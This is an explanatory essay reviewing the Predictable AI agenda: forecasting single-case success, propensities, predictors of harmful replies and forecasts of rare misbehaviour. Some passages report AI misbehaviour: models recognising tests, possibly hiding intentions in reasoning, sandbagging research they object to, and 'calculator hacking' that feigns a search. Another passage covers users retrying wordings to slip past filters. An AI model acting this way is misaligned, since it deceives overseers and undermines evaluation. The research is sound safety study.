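Many current models reason at length before they answer, which could make them more consistent by letting them correct mistakes, or less consistent by giving them more chances to make them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They generally ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into *bias*, the part due to making the same mistake every time, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance as a share of total error.

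Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions tend to take longer, but the pattern also held between runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than usual had similar accuracy, but variance made up a larger share of their error. The same was true of coding agents that took more steps than usual on a task.

But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may be more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause of it. A model that is stuck on a problem will often reason for longer, whereas a model with a larger budget has more time to find its mistakes. An operator could check the results of unusually long runs more carefully without concluding that the agent should reason less. Rabanser and colleagues also found that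 reasoning models were more reliable overall than other models, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. As the Qwen3 models grew, the share of variance fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. This doesn't necessarily make large models harder to predict, because a share can rise while the amount falls. If a model passes a software test with probability $p$, its average squared error is

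$$1-p=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

When a model succeeds with probability $p=0.5$, the variance is 0.25, which is 50% of its error rate of 0.5. At $p=0.9$, the variance falls to 0.09, but this is 90% of the error rate of 0.1. Better models may therefore fail less often while a larger share of their remaining failures is due to chance. An assessor's Brier score depends on the amount of variance, while variance as a share of error indicates what fraction of the remaining errors might be fixed by running the model again.

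Hägele and colleagues also tried averaging o4-mini's answers over several runs. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. For questions with a fixed set of answers, a company can therefore get more predictable results by paying for more runs. This rarely works for agents that act in the world, because an action such as sending a refund takes effect on the first run, before there are other runs to average it with.

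## Can unsafe behaviour be predicted as well as wrong answers?

The Predictable AI agenda aims to predict safety as well as correctness, and its formulas cover both, since $V$ can stand for "the reply does no harm". But Zhou and colleagues illustrate the framework with seven scenarios that all predict success, accuracy or test loss, and they mention content moderation only in their list of examples. Most of the evidence on safety comes from other groups. Some try to predict whether a particular request will lead to harm, as an assessor does for wrong answers. Others forecast how often a model will misbehave over many requests, which so far seems to work better.

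### Tendencies as well as abilities

The group behind the agenda has started to measure *propensities*, systematic tendencies such as bias, caution or overconfidence. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that ability alone can't explain failures. For example, a system may be very good at assigning staff to tasks and still assign them badly because it favours one gender.

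More ability should never make success less likely, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a timid system will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. The paper therefore gives each question an ideal band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$. A system with propensity $\theta$ succeeds with probability

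$$P=A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big),$$

where $a'$ sets how steeply the chance falls at the edges of the band and $A$ makes it reach 100% in the middle. The paper puts the band for this choice at −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the basic slope set to 1, the chance of success is 100% at −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If a tendency can never be too strong, $b_u$ goes to infinity and the formula becomes the usual S-shaped curve for an ability.

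Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each propensity, they made about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability wouldn't limit the results. GPT-4.1 rated the ideal band of each question, and the researchers found the value of $\theta$ that best fitted each model's answers.

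They ran 12 models without special instructions, and then with seven instructions that pushed the tendency to levels from −3 to +3. For most models and propensities, the measured level closely followed the instructed one, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. But instructions about extraversion had little effect on Nvidia's Nemotron (a correlation of 0.12), and Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking (−2.79) without any instruction.

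The researchers then tested whether propensities help an assessor. They used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, so an overconfident model will make up answers. Assessors that received only ADeLe's 18 ability demands had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the models were instructed. Adding each question's rating for ultracrepidarianism (giving answers beyond one's knowledge) raised this by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.0015 when the assessor had trained on the same benchmarks, which could easily be chance. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they raised it by 0.019, and assessors for 10 of the 12 models improved.

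These gains are small, and the assessors were still predicting whether answers would be correct. The paper shows that researchers can measure a tendency and deliberately shift it, but not that the measurements predict harm. To show that, researchers would have to write similar scales for tendencies such as manipulation and compare the forecasts with harmful outcomes.

*Beyond the high score* predicts outcomes for groups of agents. It uses a contest in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds where agents have to cooperate or compete. Labels show which of seven demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, each of the 51 scenarios makes. The paper's model estimates an agent's ability to meet each demand and multiplies these estimates, so that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's average score did, but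 for several its predictions were poor.

The test was also fairly easy. The researchers divided each scenario's results into blocks of five rounds and randomly assigned 80% of the blocks to training, so nearly all the test blocks came from scenarios that were also in the training data. A high score doesn't necessarily mean good cooperation. Some low-scoring entries seemed to reciprocate and follow conventions better than some high-scoring ones, and the winner used hand-written strategies for particular worlds.

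### From the prompt to a harmful reply

The nearest equivalent to an ordinary assessor is a detector that classifies requests as dangerous or harmless. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such detectors on the internal activity of seven language models as they processed prompts. The detectors were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, they recognised at most 43%, and in one case none. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in another unfamiliar collection.

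The detectors had mostly learned to recognise wording. When the researchers turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" into a question about making bread, the detectors still flagged 63% to 92% of them. Rephrasing the harmless prompts removed most of these errors. The detectors also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple count of words and phrases worked almost as well as the detectors on familiar data, which suggests that high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a detector recognises harm.

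Even a perfect detector of dangerous prompts wouldn't predict harm exactly, because a model may refuse a dangerous request or give a harmful reply to an innocent-looking one. *ForeSight*, by a different team (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), therefore predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful, using the model's internal state just after it produces the first token. This is slightly too late to count as anticipative, but early enough to stop the reply before a user sees anything dangerous. The predictor generally did better than moderation models that were given the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply.

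The results vary with how often the model misbehaves. On one set of test prompts, about 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were harmful, and the predictor was right about 79% of the replies. Qwen3 8B refused far more often on the same set. The published scores imply that only one of its 94 replies was harmful, and that the predictor flagged that reply and one harmless one. Its accuracy was therefore 99%, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was the best in the study, but one harmful reply is far too few to show that the method works.

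The *ForeSight* predictor also did worse on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on one collection of prompts and tested it on the other four, its average F1 score was between 42 and 72 out of 100. A predictor that always answers "harmless" can score nearly 50 when harm is rare.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests forecasts made partway through a reply. A probe scores a partial reply that is still safe, and the model then continues it eight times. The report concludes that the model's internal state contains information about how likely the continuations are to become unsafe. The forecast has to be a probability, because the same safe beginning can lead to both safe and unsafe endings.

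None of these studies trained one assessor to predict errors and another to predict harm on the same requests, so they don't directly compare how well each can be predicted. But safety assessors, like correctness assessors, lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### One request in ten thousand

Wrong answers are common and serious harm is rare, which makes harm harder to predict even with equally good predictors. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 leads to harm, and a predictor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

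| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are right. If the same predictor were used to predict the errors of a chatbot that is wrong one time in five, 96% of its alarms would be right. The AUROC is 0.99 in both cases, but the Brier skill score is 0.94 for the errors and 0.01 for the harm. A provider that reports only AUROC could therefore make a predictor of rare harm look much more decisive than it is.

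The predictor may still be worth using. Rejecting every flagged request prevents 99 harmful replies but causes 9,999 needless refusals, which is worthwhile if a harmful reply is more than about 101 times as bad as a needless refusal. The provider could also send the flagged requests to a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, so about half the remaining alarms would be correct. But the same alarming words may cause false alarms in both checks.

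Testing for rare harm also takes many requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests gets a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests with no harmful replies.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to cause harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

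The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow fairly regularly with the number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the level that 1 request in $n$ exceeds, then approximately

$$-\ln Q(n)=K\,n^{-k},$$

where $K$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. For example, suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts that 1 request in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 above 1.7%. The developer learns that a dangerous request is likely to turn up before anyone has seen the model fail.

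Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get Anthropic's Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but an operator can't use it to decide which future requests to block.

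Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of replies, explore similar prompts, keep the most extreme tenth again, and so on. If 30% of replies cross the danger threshold after three stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.3=0.0003$. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested it only for overly long or repetitive replies, and only on artificial prompts made from randomly selected tokens. The estimates are useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how often real users will see the behaviour.

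OpenAI has tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write another. A grading model counted how many of the new replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share in each category was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in that way after release.

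Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

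The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. They also point out that simulating a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one would be about 10%.

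### Deciding what counts as harm

An assessor of correctness can learn from an answer key, but there is rarely one for harm. As *AERIC* (2026) points out, harm is often implicit, and judging it depends on context as well as wording. For example, the same facts about an overdose may help a nurse but endanger someone in a crisis.

*ForeSight* dealt with this by having three language models judge each reply and keeping only the replies on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the disputed cases, which are probably the hardest to predict and which a provider still has to make decisions about.

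Small labelling errors matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and a grader catches them all but also mislabels 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will report about 110 harmful replies, of which about 100 are mistakes. An assessor trained on these labels would mostly learn to predict the grader's errors. The same error rate would rarely matter when labelling wrong answers from a chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time.

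Deception is especially hard to label because a deceptive reply may look fine. Williams and colleagues let their graders read the model's written reasoning when checking for misaligned actions. They warn that this may stop working if future models write reasoning that is harder to read or learn to hide their intentions.

### Users who adapt

A user whose request is blocked may try another wording. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each wording of a dangerous request, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it ($1-0.99^{100}$). The model might still refuse, but the miss rate the provider measured in testing understates a determined user's chance of getting past the filter.

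Jones and colleagues did not test this. Their simulated attackers didn't respond to earlier failures, and the test requests came from the same source as the requests they were forecasting. A filter also changes the data its successor learns from, because the provider never sees how the model would have replied to a blocked request.

Ordinary users change more slowly. In OpenAI's study, using conversations with the previous model instead of those with GPT-5.4 would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, much less than the mismatch in software caused. Predictions based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. But these results come from a series of fairly similar chatbots, and Williams and colleagues don't expect them to hold when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

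### Systems that recognise a test

An assessor learns from tests, so its forecasts can be wrong if a system behaves differently when it isn't being tested. Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

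A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. But if it does, collecting more results from the same tests won't correct the assessor. The simulated conversations looked much more like real use, with rates of test recognition within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations on all three of the study's measures.

A system may also be able to do a task but unwilling to do it well. For example, a model that objects to a piece of research might do it badly without saying so. An assessor that rates only the abilities a task requires can't predict this.

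Agents are harder to test realistically because their actions affect files, websites and other people. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using past records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of two records was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. With a simpler simulation, it did so only 11.6% of the time. A more capable agent might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

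## Is Predictable AI a separate field, and who has taken it up?

Groups outside Valencia and Cambridge produced much of the research on forecasting harm, as well as METR's success curves and the scaling laws, so it is fair to ask what the Predictable AI agenda adds to existing work. Zhou and colleagues argue that it has "distinctive questions, hypotheses, techniques and challenges". They also make the more modest claim that it brings "several scattered efforts" into one framework. Such a framework could be useful even if none of its techniques were new.

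The table compares the agenda with its nearest relatives.

| Approach | What the user gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable AI | The chance of a valid outcome in one case | Usually before the system runs |
| Classification with a reject option | An answer or a refusal | Before or after the system runs |
| Uncertainty estimation | The system's confidence in its output | Usually once the system has run |
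| Model routing | A choice of model for one request | Usually before any model runs |
| Explainable AI | Reasons for an output | After the system has run |
| Verification | A proof that the system meets a specification | Before deployment |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A proof of safety or a limit on the risk | Before deployment or before an action |

### Refusing and routing

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as the complaint router sorts complaints into departments. A classifier with a *reject option* also has a *rejector*, a component that decides which inputs to pass on instead of classifying. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat rejectors as close equivalents of assessors, and some of the agenda's tools come from the older research on reject options. Accuracy-rejection curves date from at least 2009. In 2004, Cèsar Ferri and his colleagues described classifiers that pass difficult cases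 to more specialised ones. Ferri later became one of the agenda's fifteen authors.

Some rejectors don't use the classifier's results. They typically learn what ordinary inputs look like and reject unusual ones. Such a rejector would accept an ordinary complaint about a bill even if the router always sent those complaints to the wrong department. An assessor trained on the router's past results would learn to reject them. Other rejectors do account for the classifier's behavior, and for an owner who has one classifier and cares only about correct answers, they do much the same job as an assessor. Beyond this, the agenda mainly extends the idea to chatbots and agents, and to outcomes such as safety or working hours saved.

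*Model routing* means sending each request to the most suitable of several models, taking account of price and speed as well as quality. Calibrated assessors can do this. Suppose model $m$ costs $k_m$ to run and has a predicted chance of success $\hat p_m$, while a wrong answer costs $w$ and a refusal costs $c$. The expected cost of using the model is

$$k_m+(1-\hat p_m)\,w .$$

The owner chooses the model with the lowest expected cost, and refuses the request if that cost is more than $c$. If running a model costs nothing, this is the rejection rule with threshold $1-c/w$.

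For example, a cheap model costs 1 cent and has a 90% chance of success, while a strong one costs 10 cents and has a 98% chance. If a wrong answer costs $1, the expected costs are 11 and 12 cents, so the cheap model is slightly better. If a wrong answer costs $5, the expected costs are 51 and 20 cents, so the strong model is better, but a person who can do the task reliably for 15 cents would be better than either.

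Many routers pick the model most likely to succeed without estimating each model's probability of success. This is enough when mistakes do little harm, but such a router gives no warning when even the best model has only a 40% chance of success. Its developers may also have to retrain it when prices change, whereas an owner with assessors only needs to update the numbers in the formula. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their benchmark and RouterBench, which ranks routers by a combined measure of quality and cost and is better suited to low-risk uses.

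### Confidence and explanations

Researchers in uncertainty estimation share the agenda's interest in calibrated probabilities, but Zhou and colleagues point out that their methods often work with only one kind of machine learning. A program that plans deliveries by searching a map has no token probabilities, but an assessor can still learn from its record which deliveries tend to arrive late.

The Predictable AI agenda includes much of the research on uncertainty estimation, because it counts a system's own estimates as one of its three kinds of predictor. It also adds predictors that don't depend on the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that PredictaBoard can also test methods of uncertainty estimation.

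Predictable AI differs from explainable AI mainly in timing. If a delivery robot drops a parcel, a researcher in explainable AI wants to know why, while a researcher in Predictable AI wants to know whether anyone could have foreseen it. Hernández-Orallo and Steffen (2025) warn that people easily confuse explanations with justifications produced after the event, and note that predictions are usually easier to check. If a chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer is that it misread a date, the user has little way of knowing whether that is true. But if an assessor gives the chatbot a 70% chance of answering questions about dates correctly, anyone can test that forecast on the next hundred such questions.

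A good explanation should help with prediction too. If a robot drops a parcel because it slipped on wet leaves, its owner can expect more trouble in autumn. ADeLe's demand ratings help with both explanation and prediction, since a rater can identify the demand that probably caused a failure. Hernández-Orallo and Steffen also favour models of AI systems that can both explain and predict. The two fields therefore overlap wherever an explanation applies beyond the original case.

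### Proofs and bounds

Engineers use verification to prove that a system is valid, for example that a car's software never accelerates and brakes at the same time. The proof holds even for inputs that nobody has tested, whereas assessors become less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. But a proof needs a precise specification, which is hard to write for a goal like getting passengers home without frightening anyone. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using proofs for the parts of a system they can specify and an assessor for the rest.

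Researchers in *Guaranteed Safe AI* have a similar aim to those in Predictable AI, but for advanced AI. According to the research group FAR.AI's page on the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, held in Berkeley, the participating scientists shared the ambition of "developing quantitative safety guarantees". These guarantees can be probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Testing after the fact may not be enough, according to the page, when people use AI where safety is critical. Pacchiardi and colleagues group a 2024 proposal from DARPA, the US military's research agency, with Guaranteed Safe AI.

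Zhou and colleagues contrast the two approaches by what each has to model. In their account, Guaranteed Safe AI requires a model of how the system responds to inputs, a model of how its outputs affect the world, and a way to judge the result. If $i$ is the input, $o$ the system's output, $x$ the resulting state of the world and $v$ the validity, these fit together as

$$p(v\mid i)=\sum_{o}\sum_{x}\,p(o\mid i)\;p(x\mid o,i)\;p(v\mid x),$$

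assuming that validity depends only on the final state. For a car, $o$ is everything the car does on the way, $x$ is where the car and everyone else end up, and $v$ is whether they are safe. An assessor estimates the left-hand side directly from past journeys. Zhou and colleagues consider this simpler, because nobody has to predict the car's behaviour or its surroundings.

This isn't quite fair to Guaranteed Safe AI, because proving a limit on harm doesn't always require predicting behaviour. If a warehouse robot physically can't move faster than a slow walk, an engineer may be able to show that no collision will seriously injure anyone, whatever route the robot takes. The separate models also have an advantage when there are few past outcomes to learn from. An engineer with a good model of the world may be able to work out how a disaster could happen even if nothing like it ever has, in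 which case an assessor would have no examples from which to learn to recognise it.

But the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model of the world is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong. Then we know only that the risk is below about 1%. Someone still has to estimate how often the model is wrong, which probably requires tests against real outcomes. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using PredictaBoard to test such guarantees.

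### Is advanced AI unpredictable by definition?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents a more basic challenge. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. He reasons that anyone who could do this could take the same actions as the system and would be just as capable, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

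Zhou and colleagues cite Yampolskiy to support their view that fully predicting behaviour is often impractical. But they argue, in effect, that validity can be predictable even when actions are not. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent under the Elo system should score about 91% of the available points. Anyone can make this forecast from the two ratings without being able to predict the moves.

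Yampolskiy's conclusion also concerns perfect prediction, so it doesn't rule out forecasts that are right 99% of the time, even for actions. In the agenda's terms, he argues that human predictors can't reduce $\mathbb Q$ to 0 for a superhuman system's actions. This doesn't determine how high $\mathbb Q$ is for any particular validity indicator.

But chess ratings can be calculated from reliable results because the rules settle who has won, and other tasks may lack such results. If an AI system designs an economic policy that no expert can judge, nobody can mark the outcome as valid or invalid, so an assessor has nothing to learn from. A mathematical proof is easier to judge because a computer can check it, even if no person could have found it.

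The other difficulty is that a chess rating predicts whether a player will achieve their own goal. A forecast that a very capable system will achieve its goal is reassuring only if people share that goal. The reply to Yampolskiy therefore works best for systems whose results people can check and whose aims they have good reason to trust. For other systems, the success of assessors on exam questions is weak evidence that assessors would work.

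### A field or a framework?

The agenda covers forecasts for single cases, made before the system runs if possible, by any available predictor and for any measurable outcome. No neighbouring approach combines all of these features, but each exists elsewhere, and the techniques are mostly standard. ADeLe uses random forests, METR uses logistic curves, and PredictaBoard uses a scoring rule that Winkler tried on rain forecasts.

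The agenda's questions are more distinctive than its techniques. One question is whether another model could predict where an assessor will be wrong. If that model finds that the assessor is overconfident about legal questions, for example, the owner can lower its forecasts on those questions, which produces a better assessor. Another level of prediction therefore helps only if it can find patterns that the assessor missed, so Zhou and colleagues expect the gain to depend on how powerful the predictors at each level are.

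For now, Predictable AI looks more like a branch of AI evaluation with its own vocabulary than a separate field. Four of the seven scenarios in the founding paper come from studies by its authors. For the other three, Zhou and colleagues restated outside work in their own notation, using scaling laws, METR's success curves, and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments on human projection. The scaling laws date from 2020, three years before the agenda began. These three scenarios show that the framework can describe other people's work, but they aren't evidence that other people have adopted it.

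### The founding group and its partners

The agenda's fifteen authors have done much of the work that uses its terms. They include all six people who wrote the 2024 *Nature* paper on larger language models and five of the seven who wrote PredictaBoard.

ADeLe has involved more outsiders. Microsoft says its researchers collaborated with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València, with support from its grant programme for foundation model research. Cambridge Judge Business School says the University of Cambridge led the study. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* also lists Carnegie Mellon, William & Mary and a Spanish centre for robotics. Still, two of the ADeLe paper's first three authors, Lexin Zhou and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, also co-wrote the founding paper. According to Hernández-Orallo's web page, the group has since started AgentGuard, another project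 with Microsoft Research Asia.

The agenda has also attracted several funders. The founding paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, along with the Valencian government and several Spanish and EU-funded programmes. Hernández-Orallo declares support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Two of the grants have the agenda's name in their titles. OpenAI funds a Cambridge programme called "AI Progress through the Lens of Predictable AI Ecosystems", and Spain funds PREDAIT, or "Towards Predictable AI". These grants suggest interest in the idea but don't show that anyone uses it. The paper doesn't give the amounts.

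PredictaBoard could provide better evidence, because it is designed for other people to enter. Entries from teams with no connection to the founders would show that others find the task worth working on. In February 2025, Pacchiardi and colleagues described a competition as "forthcoming" and suggested that someone could set up a public leaderboard. Hernández-Orallo's list of highlights, which runs into 2026, includes PredictaBoard but no competition results.

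### The same aim under other names

The Princeton study of agent reliability is a good test of the agenda's influence because its aims are similar. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This is close to the agenda's claim that predictability should come before performance. Both claims have the same weakness, since the better choice depends on how much harm a failure does.

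But they don't cite the founding paper, and they measure only the agents' self-predictions, without training an assessor. They cite the group's 2024 *Nature* paper for the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and otherwise take their framework from safety engineering. US nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and the target in aviation is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

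Their recommendations are more practical than the agenda's. They suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to real use, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. A coding assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful because a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review if nobody can tell which tasks it will fail.

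Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, start from the same engineering tradition. They argue that a claim of reliability makes sense only with a definition of failure, an *operational envelope* (the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions) and documented evidence. The operational envelope resembles the agenda's validity envelope, but engineers specify it in advance, whereas a validity envelope comes from an assessor's forecasts. For instance, an engineer might restrict a car to dry roads, and an assessor might then find that it also copes with light rain or fails on dry roads at dusk.

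Pan and colleagues also count a refusal as reliable if the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person to take over. Under the agenda's definition, such a refusal may be a success, but only if the validity indicator is something like avoiding harm rather than correctness.

They also point out that evidence about a system holds only for the exact configuration that engineers tested, so changing the prompt, model or tools means retesting the affected parts. An assessor's training data can go out of date in the same way. If a company gives its agent a new search tool, the agent may stop failing on questions about recent events, while the assessor keeps rejecting them.

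### Developers and regulators

Some commercial products already do part of what the agenda proposes. Zhou and colleagues cite Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which looks for prompts that try to bypass a model's safety rules, and the moderation filters described in OpenAI's and Meta's reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a router called Martian. These products aren't evidence that the agenda influenced their developers. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the agenda's launch event, so the agenda can hardly have led to GPT-4's filters.

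OpenAI's simulated conversations are closer to the agenda's aim of forecasting safety before release, but they forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur, not the outcome of a single request. A stronger sign of uptake would be a *system card* (the document a developer publishes about a new model) that reports an assessor's results on unfamiliar tasks and the share of requests that users could accept at a given error rate.

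Microsoft writes that ADeLe "has the potential" to become a standard framework for policymaking and security audits. The ADeLe study, which Cambridge Judge Business School quotes, states that companies and regulators had "urgently demanded" rigorous evaluation of this kind. Both statements come from the method's developers, and neither shows that an auditor or regulator uses it.

The agenda's senior author, Hernández-Orallo, has opportunities to influence policy. He sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, and he reviewed parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Through his institute in Valencia, he joined a consortium on AI safety run by NIST, the US standards agency. He also sent the EU suggestions for its code of practice on AI. However, the institutions may have chosen him for his wider work on AI evaluation, and none of these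 roles commits them to using assessors.

The AI Act may create a demand for predictions about single cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. High-risk uses include hiring, education and medical devices. But the Act's phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider might argue that reporting accuracy by group, such as sex or age, is enough.

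Frohnapfel and colleagues propose measuring *predictive multiplicity* for this purpose, rather than using assessors. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar overall accuracy make different decisions about the same person. Suppose two hiring models each judge the same 1,000 applicants and are right about 900. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 200 people, whose results depend on which model the company chose. A provider can find such people by training the model several times with small variations and counting how often the decisions conflict. The employer can then have a person review those cases.

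This method is easy to add to existing systems because it requires only retraining, and it doesn't need a record of the model's past mistakes. But the models can agree and still be wrong. If all of them learned from the same biased hiring records, they may all reject the same good applicant, and the method would find no conflict. An assessor could learn to predict that error if someone had recorded which past rejections were mistakes. Retraining is also impractical for a company that rents a large language model.

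It was also uncertain when and how the rules would apply. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 or August 2027, but the technical standards were late and the European Commission had proposed amendments.

### Obstacles to wider use

Outsiders who want to build an assessor need the base system's result on each question, but evaluators often publish only averages. A model that scores 75% on PredictaBoard's 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro got about 2,800 wrong, but that number can't be used to train an assessor without knowing which questions they were. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science* on this problem. PredictaBoard's own data reflect it, since all its models are open except three versions of GPT-4o. Anyone can rerun the questions on a chatbot, at some expense, but repeating thousands of agent tasks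 that may each take hours is much harder.

The benefits are also still small where they would matter most. A hospital that needs 99% accuracy would have gained almost nothing from PredictaBoard's assessors. A company that can accept 80% accuracy may do just as well with a stronger model. An assessor may also be out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the effort of building it.

Developers may also hesitate for commercial reasons, because a good public assessor would reveal a model's weaknesses, which competitors could use in their advertising. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise the more serious concern that a predictor of harmful replies could help attackers find the prompts that cause them. They expect the overall effect on safety to be positive, since researchers could find and fix the same weaknesses before release. That depends on researchers getting access to the assessor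 first, which a developer could arrange by sharing it with outside testers before deciding whether to publish it.
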